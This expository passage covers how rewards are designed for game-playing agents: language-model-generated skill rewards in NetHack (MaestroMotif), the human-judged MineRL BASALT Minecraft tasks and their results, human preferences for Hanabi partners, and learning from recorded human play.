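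A single reward is also a poor way to teach a long series of different activities. *MaestroMotif* (Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) divided the game into five skills: exploring, descending, ascending, trading with shopkeepers and using altars. The researchers described each skill in ordinary language, and a language model's comparisons produced a separate reward for each. Another language model wrote the code that decides when to switch between skills. The table shows how often different agents reached three places in the dungeon, including Delphi, the Oracle's home.

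| Destination | MaestroMotif | Motif | Agent given the task reward and game score | Language model playing directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gnomish Mines | 46% | 9% | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| Delphi | 29% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Minetown | 7.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

MaestroMotif had no extra training for these destinations, whereas Motif and the agent with the task reward trained separately for each one. It also completed longer tasks, on which Motif never succeeded. In 7.9% of attempts at one such task, it found the Gnomish Mines, ate there when hungry, and then reached Delphi. When the agent practised each skill in separate games, instead of all five in the same game, it failed to learn most of them. Basic skills gave it the chance to practise harder ones, because an agent has to explore and survive before it can find a shop.

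People chose the skills here and described a sensible way to alternate between them, so the process was not entirely automatic. But they didn't have to judge the agent's play, and those few descriptions were enough to produce billions of rewards.

More recent work extends the method to pictures. In *SENSEI* (2025), a model that can read images compares pairs of observations, so the game doesn't need to provide text. *VLM-AR3L* (2026) finds that giving each situation an absolute score works well when there is a clear overall measure of progress, but that comparing situations is more robust when progress is ambiguous or cyclical. NetHack has both kinds of progress, since players need to go deeper but may first go back up to a shop to prepare.

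Researchers also still use the game's own score. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) trains a language model to play NetHack directly and rewards it for each change in the score. This signal is frequent and easy to collect, but in the MaestroMotif experiments, agents with high scores rarely traded, used altars or reached distant parts of the dungeon.

### Minecraft tasks that have no score

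For some tasks in a game, nobody can write a satisfactory score. MineRL BASALT is a competition built around four such tasks in Minecraft, a game of exploring and building with blocks. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) describes the 2022 edition. In one task, the agent starts in the mountains with a bucket of water and has five minutes to build "a beautiful waterfall" and take a scenic picture of it. In another, it must build a house in the style of the surrounding village, without damaging the village, and then give a short tour. The other two tasks are to find a cave and to build a pen containing at least two animals of the same kind.

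A program could check parts of these tasks, such as whether any water is flowing or whether the pen has a gate. Writing a rule for a scenic view, or for a house that fits the village without copying its neighbours, would be much harder. The organisers therefore had people watch videos of two agents attempting the same task and choose the better one, or call it a draw. The judges had to pass a quiz on Minecraft and explain each choice. After removing careless answers, the organisers had 3,049 comparisons from 65 people, which they converted into ratings where 0 is roughly the average entry and 1 is about one standard deviation better.

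| Player | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human player 2 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
| Human player 1 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| GoUp (winning team) | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (second) | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| voggite (third) | 0.21 | 0.43 | −0.20 | −0.18 | 0.06 |
| Baseline that copies human play | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
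| Random actions | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 | −1.35 |

Both people did better than every AI agent on every task. The judges rated 37% of all comparisons as draws, often because two agents had failed in much the same way.

Although the tasks involve taste, the agents mostly lacked skill. Milani and colleagues observed that all of them could move around, and that they differed mainly in whether they could place blocks and act coherently. The judges probably rarely had to choose between two beautiful waterfalls. Human verdicts are easy to give when agents differ in such basic skills, and even a crude automatic check would be useful. Taste would become the harder problem only once agents could reliably build something.

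GoUp did best by writing much of the solution by hand. Its members labelled thousands of images so that the agent could recognise caves, animals and flat ground, and they wrote fixed routines for building pillars, walls and doors. Two other teams, KAIROS and KABasalt, worked on learning a reward from people's comparisons, which was closer to what the organisers hoped to encourage. They won research prizes, but their averages of −0.36 and −0.38 were slightly below the baseline's. The rules allowed at most ten hours of human feedback and four days of training on modest hardware, so these results show only that the approach was hard to get working on a small budget.

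*BEDD* (2023) turned the same four tasks into a permanent benchmark, but the 2022 results are too old to show how well current agents would do. Game-playing models have since become more general, and Luo and colleagues describe two, SIMA 2 and NitroGen, that use the same trained weights across commercial games. They also conclude that shared benchmarks are still stronger for play with definite limits than for sustained creative work, so progress on tasks like the village house is harder to measure. A developer could now ask a model that understands images to compare the videos, but would first need to check its choices against people's.

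### When the score is right and the partner is unpopular

Even an accurate score may leave out something people care about. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players share one score. Each player sees everyone's cards except their own, and the team can give only a limited number of hints, so success depends on understanding what a partner meant.

In 2021, Siu and colleagues had people play Hanabi with two AI partners, one following hand-written rules and one trained by reinforcement learning. The players clearly preferred the rule-based partner and rated it better on qualities such as trust and teamwork. The teams' scores did not differ significantly, so a developer who looked only at scores would have missed this preference.

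In games like this, self-play can lead copies of a program to develop private conventions that work between them but confuse other players. For example, they might treat any hint about yellow cards as an instruction to discard the oldest card. The trained partner in this study came from a method designed to avoid such arbitrary conventions, but people still disliked playing with it.

The team score is the right standard if the goal is only to win, but if the goal is a partner people want to play with, their opinion is also part of the standard, as it is for a story. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should routinely test people and AI as teams, and should measure trust, mental effort and the person's sense of control as well as results. The main objection is that such tests are expensive. Models that imitate human partners could make them cheaper,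 but the researchers recommend using these models only for early screening, because they probably understate people's biases, tiredness and variety. The researchers also warn developers to confirm that a signal taken from logs measures what they think it does before training on it.

Kulveit and colleagues report a more encouraging result from Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. Agents trained alongside a model that imitated recorded human players scored far higher with human partners than agents trained only by self-play.

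### Learning from recorded human play

When people play a game well and agents can't get started, recordings of human play are a natural substitute for a score. The usual method, behavioural cloning, trains a model to predict what the person did next in each situation, much as Chakrabarty and colleagues trained GPT-4o to predict each next word in an author's books. The BASALT organisers released more than 600 hours of such recordings and trained their baseline to copy them.

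But copying gives every action the same importance. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021) describes an earlier baseline that learned to walk up to waterfalls but usually didn't make one. A five-minute recording contains 6,000 actions, and pouring the water may be only one of them. A model that predicted every other action correctly but never poured the water would be more than 99.9% accurate and still fail the task. The voggite team gave rare actions more weight in training and added hand-written rules for what should follow them. Its agent scored 0.43 on the waterfall task, compared with −0.23 for the 2022 baseline.

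Small mistakes can also accumulate. An agent that turns slightly too far sees a view that no recording contains, makes a worse choice there, and moves further from the situations it learned from. To limit this, UniTeam's agent searched the recordings for the situation most like its own and copied what the person had done next. It searched again when the two situations differed too much or after 128 steps. The agent won second place but still did much worse than the human players.

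NitroGen is a current, larger-scale example. Its developers collected online videos of many games in which an overlay shows the player's controller inputs, so a program could extract the actions without human labelling. This makes recorded play almost as easy to collect as a click log, with similar drawbacks. The collection over-represents games that people like to stream and players who display their controls. It includes the players' mistakes and showing off, and nobody has marked which decisions were good. Games that few people film may provide too little data to learn from.

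Recordings of human play can also help an agent that doesn't imitate them. MaestroMotif added human NetHack games to the data its language model used to compare events. The method used only what appeared on the screen, not the players' keypresses, and the agent still had to learn for itself how to earn the rewards. Human games can include events that a weak agent hardly ever reaches, such as selling an item to a shopkeeper, so the reward model can learn to reward a sale before the agent has made one.
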